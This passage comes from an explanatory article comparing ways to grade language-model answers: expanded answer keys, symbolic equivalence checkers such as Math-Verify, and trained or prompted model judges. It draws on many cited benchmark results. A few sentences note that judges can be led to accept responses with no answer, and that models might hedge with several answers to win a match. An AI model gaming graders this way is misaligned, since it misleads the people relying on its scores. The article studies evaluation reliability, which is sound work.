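Agreement rates combine wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but the published scores can be used to separate them. On Natural Questions, grading with the bare-instruction key differed from human grading on 18.0% of responses, but the average score was only 1.2 points too high. The key must have led to about 9.6% of responses being wrongly accepted and about 8.4% being wrongly rejected, since those figures add up to 18.0 and differ by 1.2. The same arithmetic for the other methods gives the following errors per 100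 responses.

| Grader and key | Natural Questions: wrongly rejected | Natural Questions: wrongly accepted | TriviaQA: wrongly rejected | TriviaQA: wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original key | 14.9 | 0.9 | 13.0 | 0.3 |
| Bare instruction | 8.4 | 9.6 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Random examples | 7.1 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Type-specific examples | 6.8 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Model judge | 2.0 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 3.7 |

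All three model-written keys removed roughly half of the wrongful rejections. The type-specific examples helped mainly by keeping out bad variants. On Natural Questions, the judge nearly tied with the expanded key overall, but it rejected far fewer correct answers and accepted almost twice as many wrong ones. For a developer who worries most about false positives, this is the best evidence for a carefully expanded key.

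The result does not depend on GPT-3.5. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 2, a smaller open model. On Natural Questions, grading with its keys matched human judgments 88.9% of the time, compared with 84.8% when the model judged answers itself. On TriviaQA, using the model as a judge did slightly better, at 92.1% compared with 91.1%. The models available for both judging answers and writing keys have improved a great deal since then.

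The best key still contained obvious mistakes. Lee and colleagues looked at 50 responses that the grader judged correctly with the original key but incorrectly with the expanded one. A bad variant, usually a date, caused 47 of these errors. For a television series that returned on September 19, 2017, the expanded key included "2017", so the grader accepted September 5, 2017. The model was copying its instructions, which list "2009" as another form of January 12, 2009 in the worked examples for dates. Another worked example gives Napoleon's height as both 168 cm and "5.5 inches".

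Anyone can find these errors because the prompts are public, and deleting a bare year from a key takes seconds. The procedure had no step for checking variants before grading, so a developer who added one could probably do better than 87.9%.

### Why names and dates suit a list better than formulas

A name has only a few forms in common use, and often no rule connects them. In *Star Wars*, Darth Sidious is also Emperor Palpatine. A grader can accept both only if someone has stored the second name or a model that knows it reads the response. Dates follow rules, but they have few enough forms that a key can hold them all. With two orders, two spellings of the month, an optional "th" and an optional comma, a full date has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 forms.

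The number of ways to write an answer grows much faster for formulas. A sum of five different terms can appear in 5! = 120 orders. If each term also has two common forms, there are 120 × 2⁵ = 3,840 ways to write the sum, not counting factored forms. A program that applies the rules of addition can match all of them to a single reference answer.

Containment match is also safer with names than with numbers, which often appear in intermediate working. Lee and colleagues checked 100 responses to questions from SciQ, a set of school-style science questions, and found only two wrong responses that contained the correct term, both of which listed several answers. This is encouraging for science questions with short verbal answers, but it is weak evidence that the method works for calculations.

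Supporters of expansion can reply that a key needs only the forms that models write. Most models probably put the terms of a polynomial in the usual order, so thousands of the possible arrangements would never appear. The type-specific keys in *Return of EM* were short, with an average of 8.9 answers per question on Natural Questions and 4.3 on TriviaQA. The Freebase keys averaged more than 14 on each dataset, and grading with them agreed less well with human judgments. For formulas, the case for expansion therefore depends on key coverage, the share of correct responses that match an entry in the key. *Return of EM* did not measure key coverage for mathematics.

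Many science answers are names, though, so the evidence from question answering applies to them more directly. For example, TriviaQA includes a question about the common name for solid CO₂, and "dry ice" is as easy to list as a person's name. Technical terms need more care. Tang and colleagues warn that their prompts may fail in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where rewording a term can make it inaccurate.

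## The case for better comparison rules

Any number can be written in infinitely many ways. For example, √2/2 can also be written as 2√2/4, 3√2/6, and so on. Supporters of better comparison rules would keep the single reference answer and have the grader calculate whether a response equals it. That covers every form, including those nobody thought to list.

Software can also use calculation to mark questions that have many right answers. When students are asked for a function with a minimum at x = 0 and a maximum at x = 2, STACK, an open-source system for marking students' mathematics, can check whether each function has those properties. No list could include every correct answer, because there are infinitely many. One is x²(3 − x), whose slope, 3x(2 − x), is zero at both points, positive between them and negative elsewhere.

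### How Math-Verify compares two answers

Suppose the reference answer is √2/2 and a response ends with 1/√2 in a box. The documentation for Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* describes three steps:

1. Math-Verify tries its extraction patterns in order of priority. If a pattern matches several times, it tries the last match first. It keeps the first match that it can convert into a SymPy expression, which here is the content of the box.
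2. It cleans the LaTeX and parses it. Cleaning repairs malformed commands, turns x = 1 into 1 and 10% into 0.1, and drops units. The parser then produces an expression that SymPy can calculate with, in this case 1 divided by the square root of 2.
3. It compares the two expressions, beginning with the cheapest tests. It checks whether the texts are the same, then whether the expressions have the same structure, so that a + b matches b + a. If those tests fail, it compares numerical values to a set number of decimal places, or subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the result to zero. Since 1/√2 = √2/(√2 × √2) = √2/2, the difference is zero and Math-Verify accepts the response.

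Whether 0.7071 matches √2/2 depends on the number of decimal places used. √2/2 rounds to 0.7071 at four places but to 0.707107 at six, so it doesn't match at six. Dropping units can also make the grader accept an answer in the wrong unit, as in the torque example.

Sets, points and matrices need their own comparison rules. Zhang and colleagues wrote a grader that first sorts answers into ten types. It has equality tests for real numbers and for expressions, and the tests for the other types build on those two. For example, it compares the midpoints (1, 9/2) and (1.0, 4.5) one coordinate at a time.

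### Evidence from regraded responses

Hugging Face's regrading of its leaderboard shows that a grader can fail in many ways before it does any algebra. The old grader looked for the words "Final answer is", followed by the answer and "I hope it is correct." Each prompt included five worked examples of this format, but many models didn't follow it, and the grader then extracted no answer. Hugging Face also found parsing errors, such as reading the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0, and comparison errors, such as not matching {1} ∪ {1, 4} with the identical set {1, 4}.

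The average gain was 4.66 points, but gains varied widely by subject and model. Scores in algebra rose by 8.27 points on average, and a few models gained almost 90 points in algebra or prealgebra. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. In the overall ranking, which combined mathematics with other tests, the top four models kept their places, but some others rose by 200 places or more. Hugging Face didn't report a human check of the newly accepted responses, so the gains may include some false positives. Hugging Face has since archived the leaderboard.

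A more recent comparison, *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), helps separate answer extraction from equivalence checking. It graded the same Qwen3-8B responses in three ways. The model was supposed to end with "Answer:" followed by its answer, but it had learned to put answers in boxes.

| Grader | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for "Answer:" and compares text | 18.55% | 5.00% | 2.92% |
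| Looks for "Answer:", then for a box, and compares text | 78.15% | 73.33% | 65.42% |
| Math-Verify | 96.35% | 75.83% | 66.67% |

On MATH-500, finding the boxed answer added 59.6 points, and switching to Math-Verify added another 18.2. The post credits the second gain to symbolic comparison, which accepts 0.5 for 1/2 and 2√2 for √8. But Math-Verify also extracts and cleans answers differently, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of symbolic comparison alone. Answers in AIME, a school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so symbolic comparison can make little difference there. Math-Verify still added 2.5 points on one year's problems and 1.25 on the other's. Symbolic comparison probably accounts for most, but not all, of the 18.2 points on MATH-500.

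Zhang and colleagues tested graders' accuracy directly. They trained a model on MATH's training questions, marked its answers to all 5,000 test questions by hand, and counted how often each grader agreed with the human marks.

| Grader | Agreement with human marking |
|---|---|
| Rules from the ToRA project | 86.1% |
| Rules from the DeepSeek-Math project | 86.5% |
| MATH's original rules | 92.5% |
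| GPT-3.5 as judge | 95.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues' rules | 97.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues' rules, with GPT-3.5 as a fallback | 98.6% |

The best rules beat the model judge, but the judge was GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. The test may also overstate how well the rules work, because a model trained on MATH probably learned to write answers the way they are written in that dataset.

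### Equal answers in the wrong form

One question in that test is to factorise 36 − 4x² completely. The reference answer is 4(3 − x)(3 + x), and the response is −4(x − 3)(x + 3). A text comparison rejects the response, while a symbolic comparison correctly accepts it. But a symbolic comparison would also accept 36 − 4x², the unfactorised expression from the question.

One example in *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* has the same problem. It counts x² − 2x + 1 as correct when the reference is (x − 1)², which is right if the question asked for the polynomial but wrong if it asked for its factors.

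Developers can add rules about the form of an answer. STACK lets a teacher test separately whether an answer is equivalent and whether it is factorised. COBI's *math grader* doesn't use SymPy to simplify a response when the reference answer is a whole number, so a model can't get credit for an unfinished sum. This rule would also reject 14/2 when the reference answer is 7.

By default, Math-Verify accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but rejects the inequality when the reference answer is the interval. This is meant to stop a model from earning credit by copying an unsolved inequality from the question. However, Zhang and colleagues give a case where the default would cause a false negative. The question asks for the solution of |x − 1| < 2, the benchmark's reference answer is (−1, 3), and the model correctly responds −1 < x < 3.

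### When equality is hard to decide

Some expressions are equal only under certain conditions. If x is positive, √(x²) equals x, but if x is −3, then √(x²) is 3. SymPy assumes by default that a letter can stand for any complex number, so it won't simplify √(x²) to x. If the question states that x is a length, someone has to pass that information to the grader, or it may reject a correct response.

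There is also no program that can correctly compare every pair of formulas. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson studied expressions built from a variable x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and nested sine, exponential and absolute-value functions. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such expression, whether it equals zero for all x. Two expressions are equal exactly when their difference is zero, so the same limit applies to a grader checking whether two formulas match.

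Richardson's theorem rules out a method that works for the whole class of expressions, but programs can still settle many individual cases. A program can compare two polynomials by multiplying them out and checking that the coefficients match. Algorithms can also compare numbers built from whole numbers with arithmetic and roots, such as √2/2. According to SymPy's tutorial, no method works in general, but checking whether the difference simplifies to zero works well for most common expressions.

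In practice, software can fail on expressions that the theorem doesn't cover. STACK's documentation cites an example from the sixteenth-century mathematician Cardano:

∛(√108 + 10) − ∛(√108 − 10)

The first cube root is √3 + 1 and the second is √3 − 1, so the whole expression equals 2. STACK's algebra test can't show this, and the documentation recommends adding a numerical test when the answer is known to be a number.

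As with checking variants, a numerical test can disprove equality more easily than it can prove it. SymPy tries random values first and looks for a proof only if the difference between the two formulas comes out as zero (Smith and Durchholz, 2015, *Equivalence test*). Most wrong formulas differ from the reference answer almost everywhere, so a few random values are usually enough to reject them.

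Rounding can make two different numbers look equal. For example, e^(π√163) differs from the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so ordinary 16-digit arithmetic can't distinguish them. Using more digits would separate these two, but no fixed number of digits is enough for every pair. The random values used to compare expressions must also satisfy the question's conditions. If x is a length, testing √(x²) against x at −3 would reject a correct response, because x can't be negative.

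Even with both methods, a program may be unable to decide whether two answers are equal. SymPy's *Development Tips* explains that its equality test returns "None" in that case. A grader that can only accept or reject must then risk accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one, unless its developer sends the response to a person or a model judge.

### Xin's audit of four graders

These hard cases may be rare compared with simple cleaning errors. In an earlier test, one SymPy-based grader accepted only about 94% of reference answers when it compared each with itself, and the failures were attributed to LaTeX parsing. Xin wanted to know which surface forms caused such failures.

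Xin took 2,990 reference answers from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math, and generated 2,000 more because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the real ones. A program then applied 43 transformations to the answers. Some preserved the meaning, such as adding a line break or writing 1/3 as 12/36, while others changed it, such as altering a whole number by one. Xin also tried adding boxes, units and introductory phrases, but didn't count rejecting these as an error because not every grader is designed to handle them.

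The audit covered four graders: two configurations of Math-Verify, a text-cleaning grader from the DeepSeek-Math project, and a cascade that Xin assembled for comparison. The cascade compares text first, then numbers, then SymPy expressions. The four graders produced 307,420 verdicts in total.

Xin scored each grader only on the forms its developers say it handles, so the acceptance rates in the first column below are based on different sets of rewrites. The last column uses the published counts to give each grader's acceptance rate over all 31,266 equivalent rewrites.

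| Grader | Accepted, forms it claims to handle | Verdict rate on those forms | Accepted, all equivalent rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math text cleaning | 95.2% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX only | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | 100% | 41.7% |

The text cleaner rejected every set and unreduced fraction, so its lead disappears once the comparison includes them. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so papers that use Math-Verify need to specify the configuration. Xin calls the LaTeX configuration the library's default, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, the default reads both LaTeX and plain expressions. Neither configuration's result therefore shows how the default would perform.

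#### Spaces and full stops

For the LaTeX configuration, 93.0% of the failures came from spaces, line breaks and punctuation. This share is large partly because about half of the rewrites tested such changes, but the grader also rejected 37.2% of those rewrites and only about 2.8% of the others. It accepted all 2,062 unreduced fractions but rejected 1/2 followed by a full stop. If better cleaning fixed every spacing and punctuation failure, the grader's acceptance rate would rise from 79.9% to about 98.6%.

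Some of those failures may come from how the audit called Math-Verify. The library's LaTeX reader expects dollar signs, a box or similar markers around an expression, and the examples Xin prints have none. Hugging Face's *Releases* page indicates that Math-Verify hides internal errors unless the user changes a setting. Xin doesn't say which setting the audit used, so some apparent rejections could have been crashes.

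The audit provides little evidence about how well a working symbolic comparison would do. The cascade never rejected an equivalent rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them and crashed on every unreduced fraction. It accepted 27,299 rewrites and the text cleaner accepted about 27,190, so the numerical and symbolic steps added only about 109 acceptances. The two methods disagreed on only 0.4% of the rewrites for which both returned a verdict.

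#### Why the cascade accepts 10,001 for 10,000

The cascade's tolerance is one part in 10,000, so the allowed error grows with the size of the answer. It is 0.05 for an answer of 500, 1 for 10,000, and 25 for 250,000. When Xin tested wrong answers that were off by one, the cascade rejected all 1,081 where the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 where it was 10,000 or more. The other three graders rejected all of the wrong answers.

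The cascade accepted 16.0% of these wrong answers overall, but that figure depends on the mix of large and small numbers. The rate would be zero on AIME, where no answer exceeds 999. Comparing whole numbers exactly while keeping the tolerance for decimals would remove the error from counting problems.

#### Limits of the audit

Without the generated answers, the acceptance rates were 57.5% and 84.1% for the two Math-Verify configurations, 87.8% for the text cleaner and 88.3% for the cascade. Xin concludes that the order is unchanged, but the top two graders swapped places. The gap between the best and worst graders shrank from about 41 points to 31, which is still large.

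The audit also doesn't estimate how much these failures change any model's score. Models use some of the 43 kinds of rewrite more often than others. For example, a model that boxes its answer will usually put the full stop outside the box, where it doesn't affect grading. Estimating the effect on scores would require counting how often each form appears in real responses.

### Rewriting by code or by language model

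Xin's rewrites are guaranteed to preserve an answer's value, while variants written by a language model are not. For example, multiplying the top and bottom of a fraction by the same nonzero number can't change its value, so nobody has to check the result by hand. A language model given the same instruction may make an arithmetic mistake or copy a bad example from its prompt, as GPT-3.5 did when it shortened full dates to a year. Code is safer, but its output is less varied because it produces only the forms that a programmer anticipated.

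If a grader fails because it cleans responses poorly, neither sort of rewriting is the simplest fix. Suppose an answer key has five entries for one question, and the grader can't handle a final full stop or line break. Listing every combination would take 20 entries, while one line of code can trim both from every response to every question. Adding variants also wouldn't have helped the old Hugging Face leaderboard when it extracted nothing from a response.

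A developer should therefore fix extraction and cleaning before using a language model to expand the answer key. The order also matters for research, because if researchers test expansion on a grader that rejects answers for ending in a full stop, some of the improvement may come from variants that a simple fix to the grader would have made unnecessary.

### Answers in words

Comparison rules work best when SymPy can calculate with the answer. For words, programmers often write lists by hand. The grader in AReaL, reinforcement-learning software from Ant Group (2025), contains a long list of words to treat as units, including "mile", "east" and "monkey". Such a list may help the grader match "12 monkeys" to "12", but if the cleaning code deletes "east" from every answer, it will also delete the whole answer to a question about direction. The programmer has to anticipate each word, a difficulty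 that critics also raise about answer keys.

Better extraction can help with some verbal answers. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* also tested Qwen3-8B after training it to write more briefly. The model often wrote "Answer:" followed by its answer without a box, and Math-Verify couldn't extract names such as "Evelyn" or directions such as "north". Boxing the unboxed answers and regrading them recovered 129 of 4,000 responses, including some with mathematical expressions. This works when the response uses the same word as the reference answer, but it doesn't help with synonyms.

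In chemistry, specialised software can compare molecular structures, but someone still has to specify that "dry ice" means solid carbon dioxide. Short explanations are even harder to compare. If a question asks why a reaction slows down, "the reactants are running out" and "there are fewer molecules left to collide" may both deserve credit, but they can't be compared by subtraction, as two numbers can.

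## The case for a model judge

Whether 0.7071 is an acceptable answer for √2/2 depends on what the question asked for. An answer key doesn't include such conditions, and a comparison rule covers them only if a programmer thought of them. Supporters of a model judge would give a language model the question, the reference answer and the whole response so that it can work out what the question required. The model can also find the final answer in pages of working without an extraction rule and recognise when two differently worded explanations make the same point.

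Given the question, a model judge only has to decide whether the response means the same as the reference answer, which it can do without solving the problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this task answer matching. It is usually easier than deciding from scratch whether a response is correct, but not always. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, a correct response may look nothing like the reference graph. A grader should then check for a cycle, just as STACK checks whether a student's function has the required maximum and minimum.

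### Writing the standard into the prompt

A model judge needs instructions on how strictly to grade. Chandak and colleagues' prompt requires a response to contain at least as much information as the reference answer, so the response "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the reverse. For numbers, the prompt allows a relative error of less than 1%, which it defines as the difference between the two values divided by their mean. Under that rule 0.7071 matches √2/2, but 0.7 doesn't, because its error is 1.01%. The rule also accepts 101 when the answer is 100, an error of about 0.995%, so a benchmark of counting problems would need to require exact whole numbers.

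The same prompt allows a response to include additional possible answers and instructs the judge to check only for a match, not to assess correctness. A judge that followed these instructions literally could accept a response with both √2/2 and √3/2. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study models that give vague or multiple answers to increase their chance of a match.

Under the annotation rules in *CompassVerifier*, when the reference answer lists several possibilities, a response needs to give only one unless the question asks for all of them. Other rules cover details that a program could easily misjudge. For example, when a question asks how much a quantity decreased, −5 and 5 may both be correct, because the minus sign only repeats the word "decreased".

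For the torque question, a developer might write this standard:

> The question asks for a torque in newton metres, and the reference answer is 6.79 N·m. Accept a value within 1% of it, in any unit of torque. Accept a bare number, since the question gives the unit. Reject joules. If the response gives several different final answers, reject it.

A model judge handles the two cases that caused trouble for the expanded key, 6.8 N·m and 6.79 J. But the model may not follow its instructions, whereas a program always applies its tolerance the same way.

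### Prompted models and trained judges

A developer can prompt a general model to judge answers, as in the torque example, or train a smaller one only for judging. The prompted model is easier to adapt, because changing the standard means editing a few sentences, but it usually writes out some reasoning before its verdict, which takes time and money. Many trained judges output only a verdict, but they learn their standard from labelled examples, so changing it may require new training data.

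Trained judges can also depend on the prompt they saw in training. When *CompassVerifier* tested several judges with an unfamiliar prompt, xVerify and a judge from Tencent failed to follow the instructions at all. The largest CompassVerifier model, which had been trained on varied prompts, lost about three points of accuracy.

Chen and colleagues trained 14 versions of xVerify, with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, on their VAR dataset. On the 6,122 test examples, the 7-billion-parameter version matched the human-checked labels 97.5% of the time, compared with 96.4% for GPT-4o. Math-Verify managed only 65.9%, but the test includes multiple-choice and classification questions, for which it is a poor fit. The comparison on mathematics questions is fairer:

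| Grader | Test set, mathematics | Seven unseen datasets, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 86.7% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| xVerify, 7 billion parameters | 96.4% | 94.9% |

Even the smallest model judge beat rule-based grading by several points. GPT-4o labelled all the examples before people checked them, so any mistakes the checkers missed would favour both GPT-4o and the judges trained on its labels.

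*CompassVerifier* used a harder test, VerifierBench, with 2,817 responses. Its developers removed easy cases on which several models agreed and had people label most of the rest. The 32-billion-parameter CompassVerifier judged 90.8% correctly, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1 and 80.8% for an 8-billion-parameter xVerify. All three had difficulty with formulas, of which CompassVerifier judged 79.9% correctly and GPT-4.1 68.6%. The developers also excluded numerical answers when it was unclear how much precision was acceptable, so the test provides little evidence about answers like 0.7071, which are central to the argument for reading the question.

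One experiment in *CompassVerifier* isolates the effect of training on generated variants. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with and without the formula variants that DeepSeek-V3 had written:

| Training data | Accuracy on VerifierBench |
|---|---|
| Basic examples | 84.0% |
| Basic examples and formula variants | 86.7% |
| Basic examples and examples of common judging errors | 86.4% |
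| All three | 87.5% |

The variants added 2.7 points on their own, but only 1.1 when the judge had already trained on common errors. The team did not hold the amount of training data constant, so some of the gain may come from having more examples. Still, this is direct evidence that model-written variants can improve a judge without being added to an answer key.

The choice of grader matters in reinforcement learning too. *CompassVerifier* trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with different graders supplying the reward. The model's score on MATH-500 rose from 34.1% to 63.1% with the rule-based Math-Verify, 81.6% with a prompted general model, Qwen2.5-32B, and 83.3% with the largest CompassVerifier. Most of the advantage over rules came from using a model as the judge, and training the judge for grading added a little more.

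### Matching with and without a reference answer

Chandak and colleagues compared answer matching with multiple choice and with judging without a reference. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The correction matters because a careless grader can look good on a set with many correct responses. If 70% of responses are correct, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the true labels 70% of the time, but its π is −0.18.

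They first graded one model's responses to the hardest MATH problems:

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, with the reference answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, with the reference answer | 0.98 |

A judge with 1.7 billion parameters and the reference answer did far better than one with 671 billion parameters without it. Multiple choice did worst, mainly because the tested model could pick the right option for questions it couldn't answer without the options. However, the "true" labels in this test came from Math-Verify, a rule-based grader, so the result shows that judges can reproduce its verdicts, but not that they correct its mistakes.

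To study answers in words, the researchers removed the options from two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Two researchers graded about 800 responses on each by hand, using web searches and calculators. They kept only questions that were clear without the options and had a single correct answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 came close. When strong models judged without a reference, more than 80% of their errors were false positives.

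This is good evidence that current models can apply a matching standard the way people do. It doesn't extend to questions with several different correct answers, since the researchers removed those. The human graders also worked from the reference answers, so they and the judge would probably make the same mistake if a reference answer was wrong.

### Disputed answers

Most responses are easy to grade, so every judge does well on a test full of them. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore built two tests in *VerifyBench*. The ordinary test pairs each of 1,000 questions from 41 sources with one correct and one wrong response. For the hard test, they collected about 1.45 million responses and looked for cases on which five strong models disagreed three to two. At least two people labelled each response in both tests.

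Of the 1,000 responses in the hard set, 709 are wrong, so a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%. The first row of the table gives this baseline.

| Grader | VerifyBench | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
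| xVerify, 8 billion parameters | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion parameters | 92.6% | 87.9% |

On the ordinary test, most of the judges score much higher than the rule-based graders. Math-Verify scores a reasonable 85.6% on numerical answers but barely beats the baseline on multiple choice and text. On the hard test, GPT-4o scores below Math-Verify and hardly better than rejecting every answer. Math-Verify scores 84.5% on the hard test's numerical answers, slightly above gpt-oss-120b.

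The hard set is biased against models because Yan and colleagues chose responses that were difficult for models to grade, based on disagreements among five of them. Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-32B were among the five, which makes their low scores less surprising. The responses were not selected for being difficult for a rule-based grader. Scores on the hard set are useful for comparing judges on difficult cases, but they don't predict how often a judge will be wrong on a normal benchmark.

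Removing the reference answer again lowered the judges' scores sharply. On the ordinary test, Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and Qwen3-8B from 94.0% to 75.8%. When the judges had a reference, their remaining mistakes often involved answers that listed several values in a different order or left formulas unsimplified. The same differences in form cause simple text comparisons to reject correct answers.

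### Strict and lenient judges

Overall accuracy can hide opposite kinds of error. In *U-MATH*, Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of university mathematics and a second test, μ-MATH, for the judges that grade its solutions. For μ-MATH, they chose 271 problems that were difficult to grade and collected solutions from four models, 1,084 in all. Each judge saw the problem, the reference answer and one solution at a time.

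The table converts their results into false-negative and false-positive rates. The last column applies the formula for measured accuracy to an imaginary model that answers half its questions correctly.

| Judge | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Score for a model with 50% true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.5% | 10.5% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 29.9% | 14.1% | 42.1% |
| o3-mini | 11.0% | 9.8% | 49.4% |
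| o1 | 8.6% | 11.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 10.8% | 29.2% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 23.4% | 52.1% | 64.4% |

With these error rates, the choice of judge could change the same model's score by almost 28 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected many correct solutions, while Qwen2.5-Math 7B accepted more than half of the wrong ones. The best judges made fewer errors of both kinds, and their errors nearly cancelled when the model being graded had 50% accuracy. These are old judges and deliberately difficult cases, so a current judge should do much better on an ordinary benchmark. But a developer still has to measure both error rates, because a judge's strictness isn't obvious from its name or size.

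Critics often describe judges as lenient, and evidence from outside μ-MATH supports this. *CompassVerifier* found that most of the responses on which judges disagreed were wrong, and Yan and colleagues found that larger models accepted wrong answers too readily. Judges can also be led to accept responses that contain no answer.

A developer can estimate the two error rates from a hand-labelled sample and use them to correct the score, but this works less well if the rates depend on which model wrote the response. On μ-MATH, judges tended to do better on solutions by Llama and worse on those by Qwen. o1's F1 score, which combines its performance on correct and wrong responses, was 94.4% for Llama's solutions and 86.1% for Qwen's. A fair comparison of two models may therefore need a labelled sample of each one's responses.

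### Letting the judge calculate

Language models make arithmetic mistakes, and checking a scientific answer often takes arithmetic. A judge may need to substitute a physical constant into a formula or compare two large matrices. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) gives a 4-billion-parameter judge a Python interpreter and a unit converter. The judge chooses when to call a tool and uses the result in its verdict.

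The base model wasn't good at this. Feng and colleagues first trained it on 29,339 examples of successful tool use, then used reinforcement learning. The judge received 1 point for a correct verdict, plus 0.5 if it had used a tool, and lost 0.5 for a wrong verdict without one. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 90.0% on the cases where the judge used a tool.

The finished judge scored 91.9% on VerifyBench's hard subset and 89.7% on the science test that Zheng and colleagues built for *SCI-Verifier*. OpenAI's o3, working without tools, scored 88.7% and 87.5%. The small judge averaged 95 tokens per verdict, compared with 207 for o3. A version of CoSineVerifier without tools scored 85.4% and 85.9%, but it started from a different model and had different training, so the gap can't be attributed to the tools alone.

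Zhao and colleagues combine code and a judge in a different way. Their system, AutoVerifier, learns from its own recurring mistakes:

1. It grades 5,000 labelled examples and collects the ones it gets wrong.
2. It groups similar errors and drafts a rule for each group, with examples where the rule should apply, similar examples where it shouldn't, and conditions under which it should give no verdict.
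3. If ordinary code can apply the rule safely, the rule becomes a code module. Otherwise it becomes guidance in the judge's prompt.
4. The system tests each new code module on the full set of examples and discards it if it introduces an error.

During grading, the code runs first, and GPT-5.4 Mini judges only the responses on which every module abstains. Averaged over four tests, GPT-5.4 Mini scored 91.0% with the tests' own prompts, 91.3% with the improved prompt, and 93.1% with the improved prompt and the code. The code, which anyone can read and edit, accounted for 1.8 of the 2.1 points gained and reduced calls to the judge by 32%. Its rules had to make no errors on the 5,000 examples, but they may still make errors on a new benchmark.

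AutoVerifier suggests that a developer can use both rules and a judge. Its rules can take the question into account, as with 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, and the judge handles cases that are hard to express in code.

### Cost, stability and weaker judges

Chandak and colleagues argue that judges don't cost too much, because generating the responses costs much more than matching them to the reference answers. Across 17 models, evaluating free-form answers with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge cost no more than multiple choice, because the models wrote longer responses when they could see the options. They often started again if none of the options matched the answer they had worked out.

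That settles the comparison with multiple choice, but a model judge costs more than a text comparison, which is almost free. Chen and colleagues paid $13.09 to have GPT-4o judge the 6,122 examples in their test set, or $20.15 when it wrote out its reasoning. At those rates, a million verdicts during reinforcement learning would cost about $2,100 or $3,300. Small judges are usually used to reduce this cost, although Yan and colleagues point out that even their running time can slow training.

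Chandak and colleagues also address the worry that a judge's verdicts may change or the model may be withdrawn. They reduced random variation by setting the temperature to zero, so the judge always chose its most probable next token. They recommend judges with public weights, which a benchmark can keep using indefinitely. When they replaced DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3-4B as the judge, a few models changed places in the rankings, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

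Changing the prompt can change a judge's accuracy even when the model stays the same. When Chernyshev and colleagues replaced a request to think step by step with explicit instructions for each step on μ-MATH, Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 score rose from 69.8% to 81.5%, Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 68.2% to 61.0%, and o1's hardly changed. The accuracy reported for the same model can also differ widely between papers. On VerifyBench's hard subset, Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7% in Yan and colleagues' test and 77.2% in Feng and colleagues'. A benchmark that uses a judge therefore needs to publish the prompt and settings along with the model's name, and accuracy figures from separate papers are a poor basis for choosing between judges.

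A weak model can grade a stronger one because matching an answer to a reference is a different skill from solving the problem. Qwen2.5-Math 72B solved 68.7% of U-MATH's text problems, compared with 58.9% for the general version of Qwen2.5 72B, but the general version was a slightly better judge. With a reference answer, Qwen3-4B graded 92% of the ordinary VerifyBench responses correctly. Some models are too weak to judge, however, since Llama 3.2 1B scored 44%, which is worse than guessing. A weak judge is most likely to struggle when a strong model writes a correct answer in an unfamiliar form and the judge has to do some mathematics to recognise it. Tools help in such cases, and a list of variants of the reference answer might too.

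### Rules first, then a judge

Many developers combine the two methods by running a rule-based grader and sending only the rejected responses to a judge, as in *StudyBench*. Chernyshev and colleagues labeled μ-MATH in a similar way, but with experts in place of the judge. They trusted a program when it found an answer equivalent to the reference, and had the experts check the roughly 40% of solutions it did not accept.

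This hybrid accepts a response if either grader accepts it. A correct response now fails only if both graders reject it, so the false-negative rate can fall but can't rise. A wrong response that the rules accept never reaches the judge, so those false positives remain, and the judge may add more:

hybrid FNR = FNR of the rules × share of the wrongly rejected responses that the judge also rejects

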